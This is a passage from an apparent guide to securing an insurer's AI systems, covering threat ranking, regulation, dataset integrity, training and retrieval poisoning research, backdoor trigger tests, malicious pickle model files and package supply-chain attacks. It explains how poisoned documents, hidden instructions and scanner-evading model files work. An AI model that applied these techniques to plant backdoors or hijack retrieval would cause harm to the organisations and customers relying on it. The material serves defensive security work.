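The first question often has a fairly exact answer. Suppose the insurer halts automatic payments when a day's total is more than $20,000 above normal, and staff reliably find any pattern of false payments in their weekly review. An attacker who stays just under the limit can take about $140,000 in seven days. If the insurer can't bear that loss, it can lower the limit, or it can review payments daily, which reduces the loss to about $20,000. If the weekly review misses the pattern for four weeks, the loss is $560,000, so the insurer should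 test the review with planted examples.

The break-even calculation still helps with threats like the $2 million backdoor. A $30,000 control that halves the chance of that loss pays for itself if the attack would otherwise happen more than 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. Managers have to judge whether the attack would happen more often than that, but this is easier to discuss than its exact frequency.

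The table shows a ranking for the insurer, sorted first by harm and then by how easily someone could cause it.

| Rank | Where data crosses a boundary | Threat | Who could cause it | Harm | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer's letter to assistant to payment system | Hidden instructions trigger false payments | Anyone who can file a claim | High | Head of claims |
| 2 | Incoming documents to retrieval store | A false price list changes many answers | Anyone whose documents staff add to the store | High | Document manager |
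| 3 | Internet to staff accounts | A stolen password exposes claims and weights | An outsider with a working password | High | Head of IT |
| 4 | Model developer to insurer | The downloaded model contains a backdoor | Someone with access to the developer's data or files | High | Machine-learning lead |
| 5 | Staff to public chatbot | Customers' details leave the company | Any employee, without meaning harm | Medium | Data protection officer |
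| 6 | Claim form to fraud classifier | A claimant changes details to avoid detection | Anyone who can file a claim | Medium | Head of fraud investigation |
| 7 | Claims database to training | False labels teach the classifier to pass fraud | A clerk, or someone using a clerk's account | Medium | Head of fraud investigation |
| 8 | Customer's message to assistant | Costly queries slow the service | Anyone who can send a message | Low | Head of IT |

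Other insurers would rank these threats differently. Evasion is easy but ranks sixth here because each attempt gains the attacker one claim, while a stolen password may expose every customer. If the insurer raised the assistant's limit from $500 to $5,000, it would have to recalculate the first two rows.

Each row needs a named person as well as a job title. NIST wants a human to be responsible for the actions of every AI system. The head of claims is a better owner for false payments than the machine-learning lead, because she can decide to pay claims more slowly if safety requires it.

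The owner then turns the threat into a requirement that someone can test. "The assistant must resist prompt injection" is a poor requirement because no test could show that the insurer has met it. "The payment system rejects any automatic payment above $500 or to an account not already on file, whatever the assistant sends" is much better, because a tester can request a $501 payment and check whether the system rejects it.

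### Which outside requirements bind

Some requirements come from outside the organisation, but few of those specific to AI security are binding. The main exception is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be resilient against unauthorised attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Developers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

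The article requires measures to suit the circumstances and the risks, but it sets no threshold for resilience and does not mention prompt injection by name. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those that machine-learning researchers use.

Article 15 does not yet apply. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a few weeks before that date. According to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products such as machinery. The National Law Review warns organisations against treating the amendment as a broad pause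 in AI regulation.

Even then, Article 15 may not cover the insurer's models. The Act classes AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk, and neither model does that. But if the insurer began using fraud scores to set health premiums, it would probably bring the fraud classifier under Article 15. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that prices health or life cover stays high-risk even if it also detects fraud. William Fry sees an exception only where fraud detection is a properly separate system with its own purpose. The inventory should therefore record each model's purpose as well as its location.

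The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary, although many of its provisions use the word "shall". Its 13 principles cover the whole life of a system, from threat modelling and asset tracking to the disposal of data and models. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on the code in 2025 and followed it with a European standard, EN 304 223, in 2026. The standard is also voluntary, but a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

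NIST's Cyber AI Profile is also advice. *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could still come to use it as a benchmark for reasonable care. The preliminary draft gave each security outcome a priority from 1 to 3 in each of three focus areas. After more than 1,400 comments, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) proposed dropping these priorities, partly because a hospital and a retailer need different ones. If NIST drops them, organisations will have to produce their own ranking, as the insurer did.

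According to the same essay, NIST uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" throughout the draft where AI makes no material difference. Its example is encryption, which is no different for model weights than for other stored data. Some commenters objected that the phrase could hide risks distinctive to AI, such as prompt attacks and the theft of weights. NIST now prefers to state that it identified no AI-specific considerations for the organisation's security programme. A certificate holder can use entries marked this way as a rough guide to where existing skills are enough.

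NIST's control overlays are meant to be more detailed. Each overlay adapts a selection of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The fraud classifier would come under predictive AI, which includes classification services in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*. The assistant would need the overlays for generative AI and single agents. NIST says in its answers about the project that organisations do not have to use any of the overlays.

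In October 2026 NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order of 29 September required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents keep their titles, so a search for the overlays may need both names. NIST had planned to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027, but in early December 2026 the project page still listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI.

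The outline nevertheless shows how NIST (2026) intends to work. NIST matches the attacks in its adversarial machine-learning taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, then adds guidance for each stage of a model's life. It assumes that the organisation already has the catalogue's moderate set of controls, so a company without them would have to put those in place first. The draft guidance extends the principle of least privilege from users to services, models and pipelines. NIST tabulates 11 controls as examples. It keeps the wording of each requirement, adds explanation to all 11 and adjusts the parameters of one, vulnerability scanning. The list is incomplete, and NIST has asked whether it needs controls that the catalogue lacks.

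## Keeping training and reference data intact

Two of the threats the insurer ranked, a false price list in the retrieval store and false labels on old claims, involve changes to data. The controls against them run from the insurer's choice of sources until just before each training run. A Security+ holder will already know most of these controls, because they use hashes, signatures, access rights and logs. General security training helps less with deciding whether data that passes all these checks is safe to train on.

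The May 2025 joint guidance from NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their partners covers three risks. The first is the data supply chain, which brings in data that someone else collected. The second is maliciously modified data, the guidance's term for poisoning. The third is data drift, in which incoming data diverges from the data the model learned from, usually without an attacker being involved. NSA (2025) addressed the guidance especially to owners of US defence and national security systems, but most of the advice would suit an insurer.

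### From the source to the training run

The NSA advises organisations to use authoritative sources wherever they can. The insurer's 50,000 claims come from its own database, but customers, garages and adjusters wrote much of what is in it, so the team should judge each field by who filled it in. The amount paid is fairly trustworthy because it comes from the payment system. The description of the accident is less trustworthy because it comes from someone seeking a payout.

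If the insurer buys data, NSA suggests asking the supplier to certify formally that it contains no known compromised material. The certificate covers only what the supplier knows about. For data collected from the open web, the guidance recommends looking for agreement between sources, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. The guidance advises organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use such data for now.

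The next step is a provenance record, which adds each batch's date and extraction program to the sources and agreements already in the inventory. The insurer should also keep the original claim number with every training example. If investigators discover next year that a garage has been inventing repairs, the team can use the claim numbers to find every example from that garage instead of searching 50,000 free-text descriptions.

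The team then freezes the dataset as a numbered version, hashes it and signs it. Hashing each record as well as the whole file helps the team locate a change, because a file hash alone shows only that something changed. The record hashes need little storage, since 50,000 of them take up 1.6 megabytes with SHA-256. When someone corrects a date in version 12, the team saves the result as version 13, with new hashes and that person's signature, and keeps version 12 unchanged. NSA wants any lasting change, even cropping an image, stored as a new entry. It also recommends signature methods that would withstand a quantum computer.

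Few accounts should be able to write to the training copy. Adjusters need to edit the live claims database, but a scheduled program can copy claims from there, and the training program only needs to read the copy. A clerk should also need a second person's approval to change a closed case's label from "fraudulent" to "honest". CISSP holders will recognise this as separation of duties.

Each change also goes into an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not edit or delete them. Each entry usually contains the hash of the one before, so anyone who rewrites an old entry also has to recompute all the later hashes. An administrator who controls the whole log could still do that, so the insurer should send the latest hash to a system that the administrator cannot change. NSA recommends such a signed ledger so that no single party can alter data unnoticed, but accepts that organisations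 sometimes need to delete old material. The insurer can keep claims outside the log, delete one when the law requires it, and log the deletion.

Before every training run, a program recomputes the hashes, verifies the signatures and compares the result with the approved version. If the check fails, the NSA advises aborting the run and auditing the database for changes. Most failures will have an ordinary cause, such as a script that reformatted dates, and staff will be tempted to skip the check when a deadline is close. The insurer could allow this only if a second person signs off. The check should also cover the program that loads the data, because that program can alter claims in memory.

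### Unchanged data can still be bad

Hash checks cannot detect data poisoning that predates the first hash. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks on public datasets that show when hashing does and doesn't help.

Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to serve different images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million images. To test whether so few would matter, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in a local copy and trained a model on it. In 60% of attempts, they made the model give a chosen image a chosen wrong label. They also bought some expired domains and counted more than 800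 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

Hashes would prevent this attack if the people who compile the list published a hash of each image and the people who download it discarded any image that didn't match. But many harmless images would also fail the check, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images had changed noticeably within months of release. The team checked a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious. A strict hash check would have discarded more than two-fifths of the dataset, although nobody seems to have carried out the attack.

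The other attack uses Wikipedia, which publishes a snapshot of itself twice a month. The snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out when it will reach a given page and make a false edit just before. A volunteer may undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot keeps it. A hash can't detect the false text, because it was already there when Wikipedia made the file. NSA repeats an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia can counter the attack by visiting pages in random order or by holding edits back until someone has reviewed them.

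Six of the ten datasets in the original study later adopted the recommended integrity checks, and the most popular download program received a patch to support them. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. Two older datasets did publish hashes, but nearly all third-party download programs did not check them. Anyone who audits a team's data controls should therefore ask to see the check reject a file, not just confirm that hashes exist.

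The insurer doesn't train on LAION, but it would have the same weakness if it fetched a trade association's price list from a web address every month. It should save each list on arrival, compare it with the previous one and have someone review large changes before the assistant can use the new list.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers long described poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controls. That made large models seem safer, since even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

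The team trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model's training data had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models, and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

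Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data, for the 13-billion-parameter model. For the smallest model, they made up 0.0035%, a share more than 20 times as large, but the result was similar. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

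Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the insurer's situation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples in which it complied when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The insurer has 50,000 claims, which is within that range, so it can't assume that the size of its dataset protects it.

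The study leaves several questions open. Gibberish is a nuisance and easy to notice, whereas a backdoor that approves payments would have to produce one particular action in the right circumstances. The team did not test whether backdoors from pretraining (the first, general stage of training) would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions against reading too much into the result, because the largest model tested was much smaller than today's leading ones and nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor that steals data.

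In its own account of the study, Anthropic states similar limits and adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training data. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. This is fair, but the defender has that advantage only if they inspect both.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a comment planted on a public web page would end up in a training set. It found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of pages would yield a poisoned document. An attacker who wants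 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is a lot by hand but feasible with automated posting.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor through the full course of training. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. A file path containing a particular company's name was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their 4-billion-parameter model did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts.

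That result is much worse than gibberish, but it took about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, with a weaker trigger and a single training run, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. It was far less reliable than the backdoor in the 2025 study, which used a tenth as many documents. The comparison is rough because the triggers and the later training differ, but it suggests that 250 documents is not a general threshold.

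The two 2026 papers disagree about whether larger models retain more of a poison's effect. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better, with its success rate rising from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect during later training, keeping about 40% at 65 million parameters and less than 15% at 709 million. But their poison was a general preference with no trigger, such as favouring Boeing over Airbus, and clean training may wear that down more easily than a response to a rare trigger that doesn't appear in the clean data. Neither team trained a model close to 70 billion parameters, so the insurer can't tell from these papers how well its own model would retain a backdoor.

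### How many records to inspect

The insurer can inspect its own 50,000 claims, but not the text its downloaded model was first trained on. A short calculation gives the number of claims it needs to read.

Suppose 250 of the 50,000 records are bad, or 0.5%. A record drawn at random is sound with probability 0.995, and the chance that *n* draws are all sound is 0.995 to the power *n*. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 600, so 600 random draws have about a 95% chance of including at least one bad record. Dividing three by the share of bad records is a quick way to get almost the same number of draws.

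If the same 250 records are hidden among 10 million, the reviewer has to draw about 120,000. At two minutes each, 600 records take 20 hours and 120,000 take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. The review takes 200 times as long, yet the attacker's task is hardly any harder if Souly and colleagues are right that the number of poisoned records needed stays constant.

A reviewer may draw a bad record and not recognise it. Random gibberish is obvious, but a claim with a false label looks like any other, and the reviewer may have to reopen the investigation file to see that the label is wrong. If reviewers recognise only one in ten of the bad records they draw, they need to draw ten times as many records. The table gives the approximate number of draws needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one bad record.

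| Records to draw from | Bad records among them | Draws if reviewers recognise every bad record | Draws if they recognise half | Draws if they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 claims | 250 | 600 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| 10 million documents | 250 | 120,000 | 240,000 | 1.2 million |
| 2,000 claims changed since the last version | 250 | 23 | 47 | 240 |

The last row shows the benefit of keeping dataset versions. If the team has already reviewed version 12 and the log lists 2,000 changes since then, reviewers can draw their sample from those 2,000 alone. This can find poisoned data only if it arrived with the changes, so the team should review the first version more thoroughly than any later one.

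A suspicious entry is a sign that someone may have tampered with the dataset. Finding one does not clean the dataset, but the team can then use the provenance record to look for other entries from the same source.

### Adding clean data

The joint guidance also recommends adding clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones so that the model "forgets" them, but only when few examples are poisoned. Souly and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, since 100 times as much clean data barely weakened their attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that clean data can even make a backdoor stronger.

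In their main experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words, and a second copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for users with other names, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

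Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the name Michael always appears with the number task in the poisoned lists, so those lists don't show which of the two goes with the hidden trait. Clean lists without the name provide the contrast, and the model learns to associate the trait with the name.

An image experiment is closer to the fraud classifier. The team trained a small classifier on 500 handwritten digits with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled examples of some other digits. Initially, the patch made the classifier mislabel 9.8% of those other digits. The figure rose to 60.5% after the team added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched copies of the digits they had poisoned. At the insurer, the patch could be the name of one garage, and the clean examples could be similar, honestly labelled claims from everyone else.

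The effect occurs only when the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger, and when there are enough poisoned examples. Unrelated clean data weakened the backdoor in some tests, and the language models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Even so, the insurer shouldn't rely on dilution. It should also test a suspicious batch mixed with the data it would join, because a model trained only on that batch may look harmless.

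### Poisoning the retrieval store

An attacker who wants the claims assistant to give a false answer can plant a document for it to look up, without tampering with its training. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that this takes little effort. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for answering questions with a retrieval store.

The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants a text. For the attack to work, the search program must select the text for that question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues write one part of the text to meet each condition and join them. The part for the search program can be as simple as the question itself, and the other part is a plausible passage that supports the false answer. The attacker does not need to see the store or query the model.

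With five such texts per question, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on a set of general-knowledge questions, although the store held 2.68 million clean texts. The store's size offers little protection because the search program passes only a handful of texts to the model, and the attacker writes the planted ones to be among them. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that uses one text per question. In that text, the attacker mentions the correct answer, calls it outdated and claims that the latest data supports the false one. At the insurer, it might read like a notice that last year's limit on windscreen repairs no longer applies.

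Random inspection is an impractical way to find planted texts. A reviewer would have to read about 90,000 of the insurer's 200,000 documents to have a 95% chance of coming across at least one of five planted texts.

Controlling who can add documents is much more effective. The insurer can keep policy wordings and price lists in one collection, where only the document manager can publish, and customers' letters in another. The search program should retrieve a customer's letters only for that customer's own claim. A claimant who plants a false price list can then affect only their own case. The letter could still contain hidden instructions, so the insurer should also limit what the assistant may do.

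A retrieval store is easier to repair than a model, because removing a false document takes effect without retraining. To find earlier answers that relied on that document, the insurer needs a log of the documents used for each answer.

### Filters, outlier detection and trigger tests

Some poisoned data will get past the controls on sources and access, so teams also try to detect it by its content or by its effect on the model.

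Filters that remove rule-breaking or poor-quality text catch crude poison reasonably well. Graf and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite training text, as some developers do to improve quality, removes gibberish but leaves about two-thirds of planted false claims. Ordinary quality filters removed most pages with planted comments, but they also removed most pages with genuine ones, so they barely distinguished between the two. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary technical prose that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. In the largest model, this prose worked on 92.7% of prompts, compared with only 3.2% for imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could spot by their format.

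Outlier detection, which NSA recommends before training, looks for records that differ statistically from the rest. It depends on poisoned records being rare and unusual, but in a retrieval store an attacker can add more of them and make them look normal. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a detector that uses the search program's relevance scores. With one planted text among the five that the model received, the detector stopped 59 of 60 answers containing the attacker's false claim. With five, it stopped none. The model's input was then mostly or entirely poison, which left little normal text to compare it with.

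Dahal and Xiong also tested TrustRAG, which filters the retrieved texts and tries to resolve contradictions between them. With five planted texts, it reduced the number of answers containing the false claim from 96 in 100 to 32. With one planted text, the number stayed at 60, but many of the answers given with TrustRAG mentioned the false claim only to reject it. When a language model judged which answers endorsed the claim, the number fell from 35 to 11. Adding an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61. The tests used 100 questions per dataset and fairly small models, so the exact figures may not carry over. An insurer that buys such a defence should still ask what the vendor counted as a success.

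Other defences work on the search step. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes two methods. One splits documents into parts before comparing them with the question, and the other masks words to see which ones account for a suspiciously high score. In one test they cut an attack's success from 90% to 2% or less. That attack swaps individual words to raise a document's score, which leaves traces that a fluent, relevant passage might not. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) summarises a broader benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences, in which combined defences worked better than single ones but still let some attacks through. It also argues that detection depends on the kind of documents in the store, so the insurer would have to test a defence on its own policy wordings.

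Trigger tests examine the finished model. Ordinary accuracy tests can't replace them, because a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%. But in a trigger test, the tester has to guess the trigger, and a near miss may reveal nothing. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases similar to their triggers, the models mostly behaved normally. Hu and colleagues' trigger was easier to hit by accident, because any path with the company's name set it off, even paths that weren't in the poisoned data.

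The insurer can therefore begin with names from its own business. To test the fraud classifier, it could take 1,000 claims that investigators proved fraudulent, insert the name of each garage it works with in turn, and count how often the label changes to "ordinary". With 400 garages, that makes 400,000 predictions, which require little computing power for a small classifier. If inserting one garage's name changes the label on 90% of the claims, and inserting any other name changes it on about 5%, someone should look at that garage's training records. The test would miss a trigger that combines two fields, such as a garage and a particular sum. The insurer will probably need a data scientist to design the test.

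Some teams try to remove triggers by cleaning the input. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested this on a model that controls a robot from camera images. The backdoor kept at least 84% of its original success when the images were compressed or blurred, and also when the model was trained further on clean data. The trigger was an object in the scene, which is still recognisable in a slightly blurred picture. By the same reasoning, correcting spelling or stripping odd characters from a claim would not remove a garage's name used as a trigger.

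### Drift or an attack

Models also get worse without an attacker. Repair prices rise, customers start to photograph invoices instead of scanning them, and new kinds of cars get damaged in different ways. The fraud classifier learned from older claims, so it slowly makes more errors.

NSA's rule for telling drift from poisoning is that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. This is a sensible way to decide what to look at first. If the average windscreen claim rises by 4% over a year, the team can schedule retraining. If the share of one garage's claims that the classifier passes jumps from 60% to 98% in a week, someone should investigate that day.

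A team following the rule can mistake drift for an attack or an attack for drift. One of the guidance's examples of drift is a data field that changes from miles to kilometres, which happens overnight without an attacker. A patient attacker can also add a few false records a month so that the change looks like drift. In either case, the team should check the change log. A sudden shift that matches a logged software update is probably harmless, but a slow one that comes from a single supplier is worth a closer look.

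The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent data, which gives an attacker another chance to insert poisoned examples. Investigators have also had the least time to examine recent claims. The insurer could hold new claims for three months before training on them, though the classifier would then always be a little out of date. It should also keep a fixed set of old, carefully verified claims for testing and never train on them. If a new version does worse on that set, the new data may be the cause.

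### Signs that the controls are working

A manager can check most of this without knowing any machine learning by picking a model in use and asking which dataset version it was trained on, who signed that version and where its records came from. A team with working controls should be able to answer within an hour or so. If the answer depends on someone who has left, the team does not have a usable provenance record.

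She can also have someone change a single label in a copy of the approved dataset and start a test run with it. The run should stop before training begins, and the alert should identify the changed record. If a year passes without a failed check, the check may have stopped running, since routine format changes ought to cause a few failures.

To test the reviewers, the team can plant 20 false labels in the sample and count how many the reviewers find. If they find four, they recognise about one bad record in five, and the sample has to grow from 600 records to 3,000 to compensate. The team needs to mark the planted records in the log so that someone removes them before training.

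A tester can check the retrieval store by submitting a price list for a car part that does not exist, through the same route an outsider would use. Ideally, the list never reaches the collection that serves all customers. If it does, the insurer should measure how many days pass before someone notices, and see whether it can use the log to find every answer that relied on the list.

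## Checking models and software obtained from others

The insurer downloaded its language model and most of the software that runs it, and a harmful download can do damage as soon as someone opens it. Security staff already check who published outside software, confirm that nobody altered it in transit, and test it on an isolated system before using it. The same routine works for models, but staff also need to learn which model files can run code.

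### Why opening a model file can run code

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving an object and rebuilding it later. A pickle file holds a list of instructions, which Python executes in order when it loads the file. The instructions might create an empty table, fill it with numbers, fetch a function from a library and call that function with certain values. Pickle allows function calls because some objects can't be rebuilt without them. But whoever wrote the file chose the function, and they can choose one that runs any command on the computer.

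An attacker therefore needs to add only a few instructions to a working model file. The model still loads and answers normally, but the added instructions run as soon as the file is loaded and copy passwords or install a program. They have the same access as the person who opened the file, so a data scientist who tries out such a model on a work laptop exposes every account the laptop is logged in to.

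Safetensors, a file format from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, contains no instructions for the loading program to execute. The file starts with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is the numbers. A malformed file could still exploit a bug in the loading program, but a developer can fix that like any other bug.

The format protects only the weights. Some models come with Python files that define an unusual design, and the loading library runs these files if the user switches on an option called "trust remote code". Staff may switch it on simply to follow the instruction in an error message. The insurer should refuse bundled code unless someone has reviewed it.

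If a model exists only as a pickle file, the loading program can restrict which functions the file may call. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has done this by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Earlier versions offered the restriction as an option, but a flaw disclosed in April 2025 let a malicious file get around it. The insurer should therefore check the PyTorch version as well as the setting.

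### Scanners and isolated machines

A file scanner searches a model file for dangerous instructions. Most scanners use a denylist, a list of functions known to be harmful. *PickleBall* (2025) shows the weakness of this approach with a file that writes to a location the attacker chooses. The scanner ModelScan missed it because its denylist did not include the less common Python library that the file used for writing.

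*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 ways in which five machine-learning frameworks load pickle files, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. It also found 133 existing functions that an attacker could misuse, and 89% of them got past even the best scanner. Researchers built these attacks to avoid detection, so the figures don't measure what share of real malicious files a scanner would miss. Scanning takes little effort and catches crude attacks, but a clean result is weak evidence that a file is safe.

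Other scanners, such as ModelTracer, load the file and monitor what it does. In one of the tests in *PickleBall*, ModelTracer detected a malicious call only after the call had run. Detection that late is acceptable on a machine with nothing to steal, but not on a data scientist's laptop.

The insurer can set up such a machine as a disposable virtual machine with no network connection, no stored passwords and no access to other files. Staff load the pickle file there, save the weights as safetensors, copy out only the new file and delete the machine. Any malicious code stays behind, whether or not a scanner detects it. A virtual machine is better than a container for this because containers share the core of the host's operating system. Malware analysts already work this way, so a security specialist will need little new training.

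### From download to internal registry

The table gives an intake procedure for a downloaded model. General security staff can do the first six checks without loading the model. The machine-learning lead should design the behavioural test.

| Check | What the insurer does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Follows the link from the developer's own website and compares the account name letter by letter | An attacker may control the real account |
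| Exact version | Records the version's unique code instead of a label such as "latest" | That version may have been harmful from the start |
| Hash | Hashes every file and compares the results with the published codes | An attacker may have replaced both the files and the codes |
| Signature | Verifies that the expected publisher signed these files | The publisher may have signed a harmful file |
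| Format | Accepts safetensors and rejects pickle files and unreviewed code | The loading program may have a bug |
| Scan | Scans all files, including the small ones | The scanner may not know the attack |
| Behavioural test | Runs the model in isolation on standard tests and on 1,000 past claims | A backdoor may need a trigger that nobody tried |
| Registry entry | Stores the approved files with their hashes, test results and the approver's name | Someone with write access may change the entry |

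The checks should cover the small settings and template files as well as the weights. A 70-billion-parameter model typically comes as about 30 files of weights, plus settings and a template that combines the instructions and the customer's message into one input. Someone who edits the template can add an instruction to every request without changing the weights.

If the model's score in the behavioural test is well below the developer's published results, the insurer may have the wrong version or a damaged file. The team should also record the model's answers to the 1,000 claims so that it can compare them with the next version's answers.

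A model registry, an internal store of approved models, is useful only if the servers refuse to load a model from anywhere else. Each server can recompute the model's hash when it starts. For a 140-gigabyte model read at one gigabyte a second, this takes a little over two minutes, which is tolerable for a server that restarts once a week. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the insurer has to add its own signature to the fine-tuned model. The new registry entry should name the original model and the version of the claims dataset.

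A manager can test the registry the same way as the dataset check, by having someone change one byte in a copy of an approved model and confirming that a test server refuses to load the altered copy.

### Model signatures and bills of materials

To sign a model, the publisher hashes each file and signs a list of the hashes. Verification fails if anyone later changes, adds or removes a file. Some publishers sign with a private key that they keep for years. Others use Sigstore, a free service. A person or build system logs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate valid for a few minutes, then records the signature in a public log. With Sigstore the publisher has no long-lived key to lose, but the user has to know which identity should have signed the model.

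As with a signed dataset, a valid signature shows who approved the files but not whether they are harmless.

A bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. For software, it names each package and version. For a model, it can also name the original model, the training datasets, the fine-tuning and the licences. The list is only its author's claim, and a developer who doesn't know that a dataset contained poisoned text will list the dataset in good faith.

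A bill of materials is mainly useful for finding affected components quickly. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, a package for calling the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM, which makes a package for calling many providers' models, could tell its users that it did not include mistralai. An insurer with a bill of materials for each deployment can check with one search whether any of them includes a compromised component, even if another package brought it in.

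In 2026 buyers can't count on getting a signature or a bill of materials with a model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a common model-signing tool in April 2025, and Nvidia signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue, but many models on public platforms still have no signature from their developer. The two main formats for bills of materials have fields for models, CycloneDX since 2023 and SPDX since 2024, but developers can leave the fields on training data vague or empty. The insurer can ask for both a signature and a bill of materials in its contracts. For a free download, it will often have to write an incomplete bill of materials itself.

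### Packages that update themselves

The software around the model is mostly packages, which are bundles of ready-made code. Python programmers install most of them from a public index called PyPI. Each package can require others, so the claims assistant may depend on several hundred that nobody at the insurer chose. The packages all run with the assistant's access.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package on PyPI, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The malware collected passwords, keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company discovered the malware. A code editor plug-in had installed LiteLLM as a dependency, and a bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that bug, the company might have taken longer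 to discover it.

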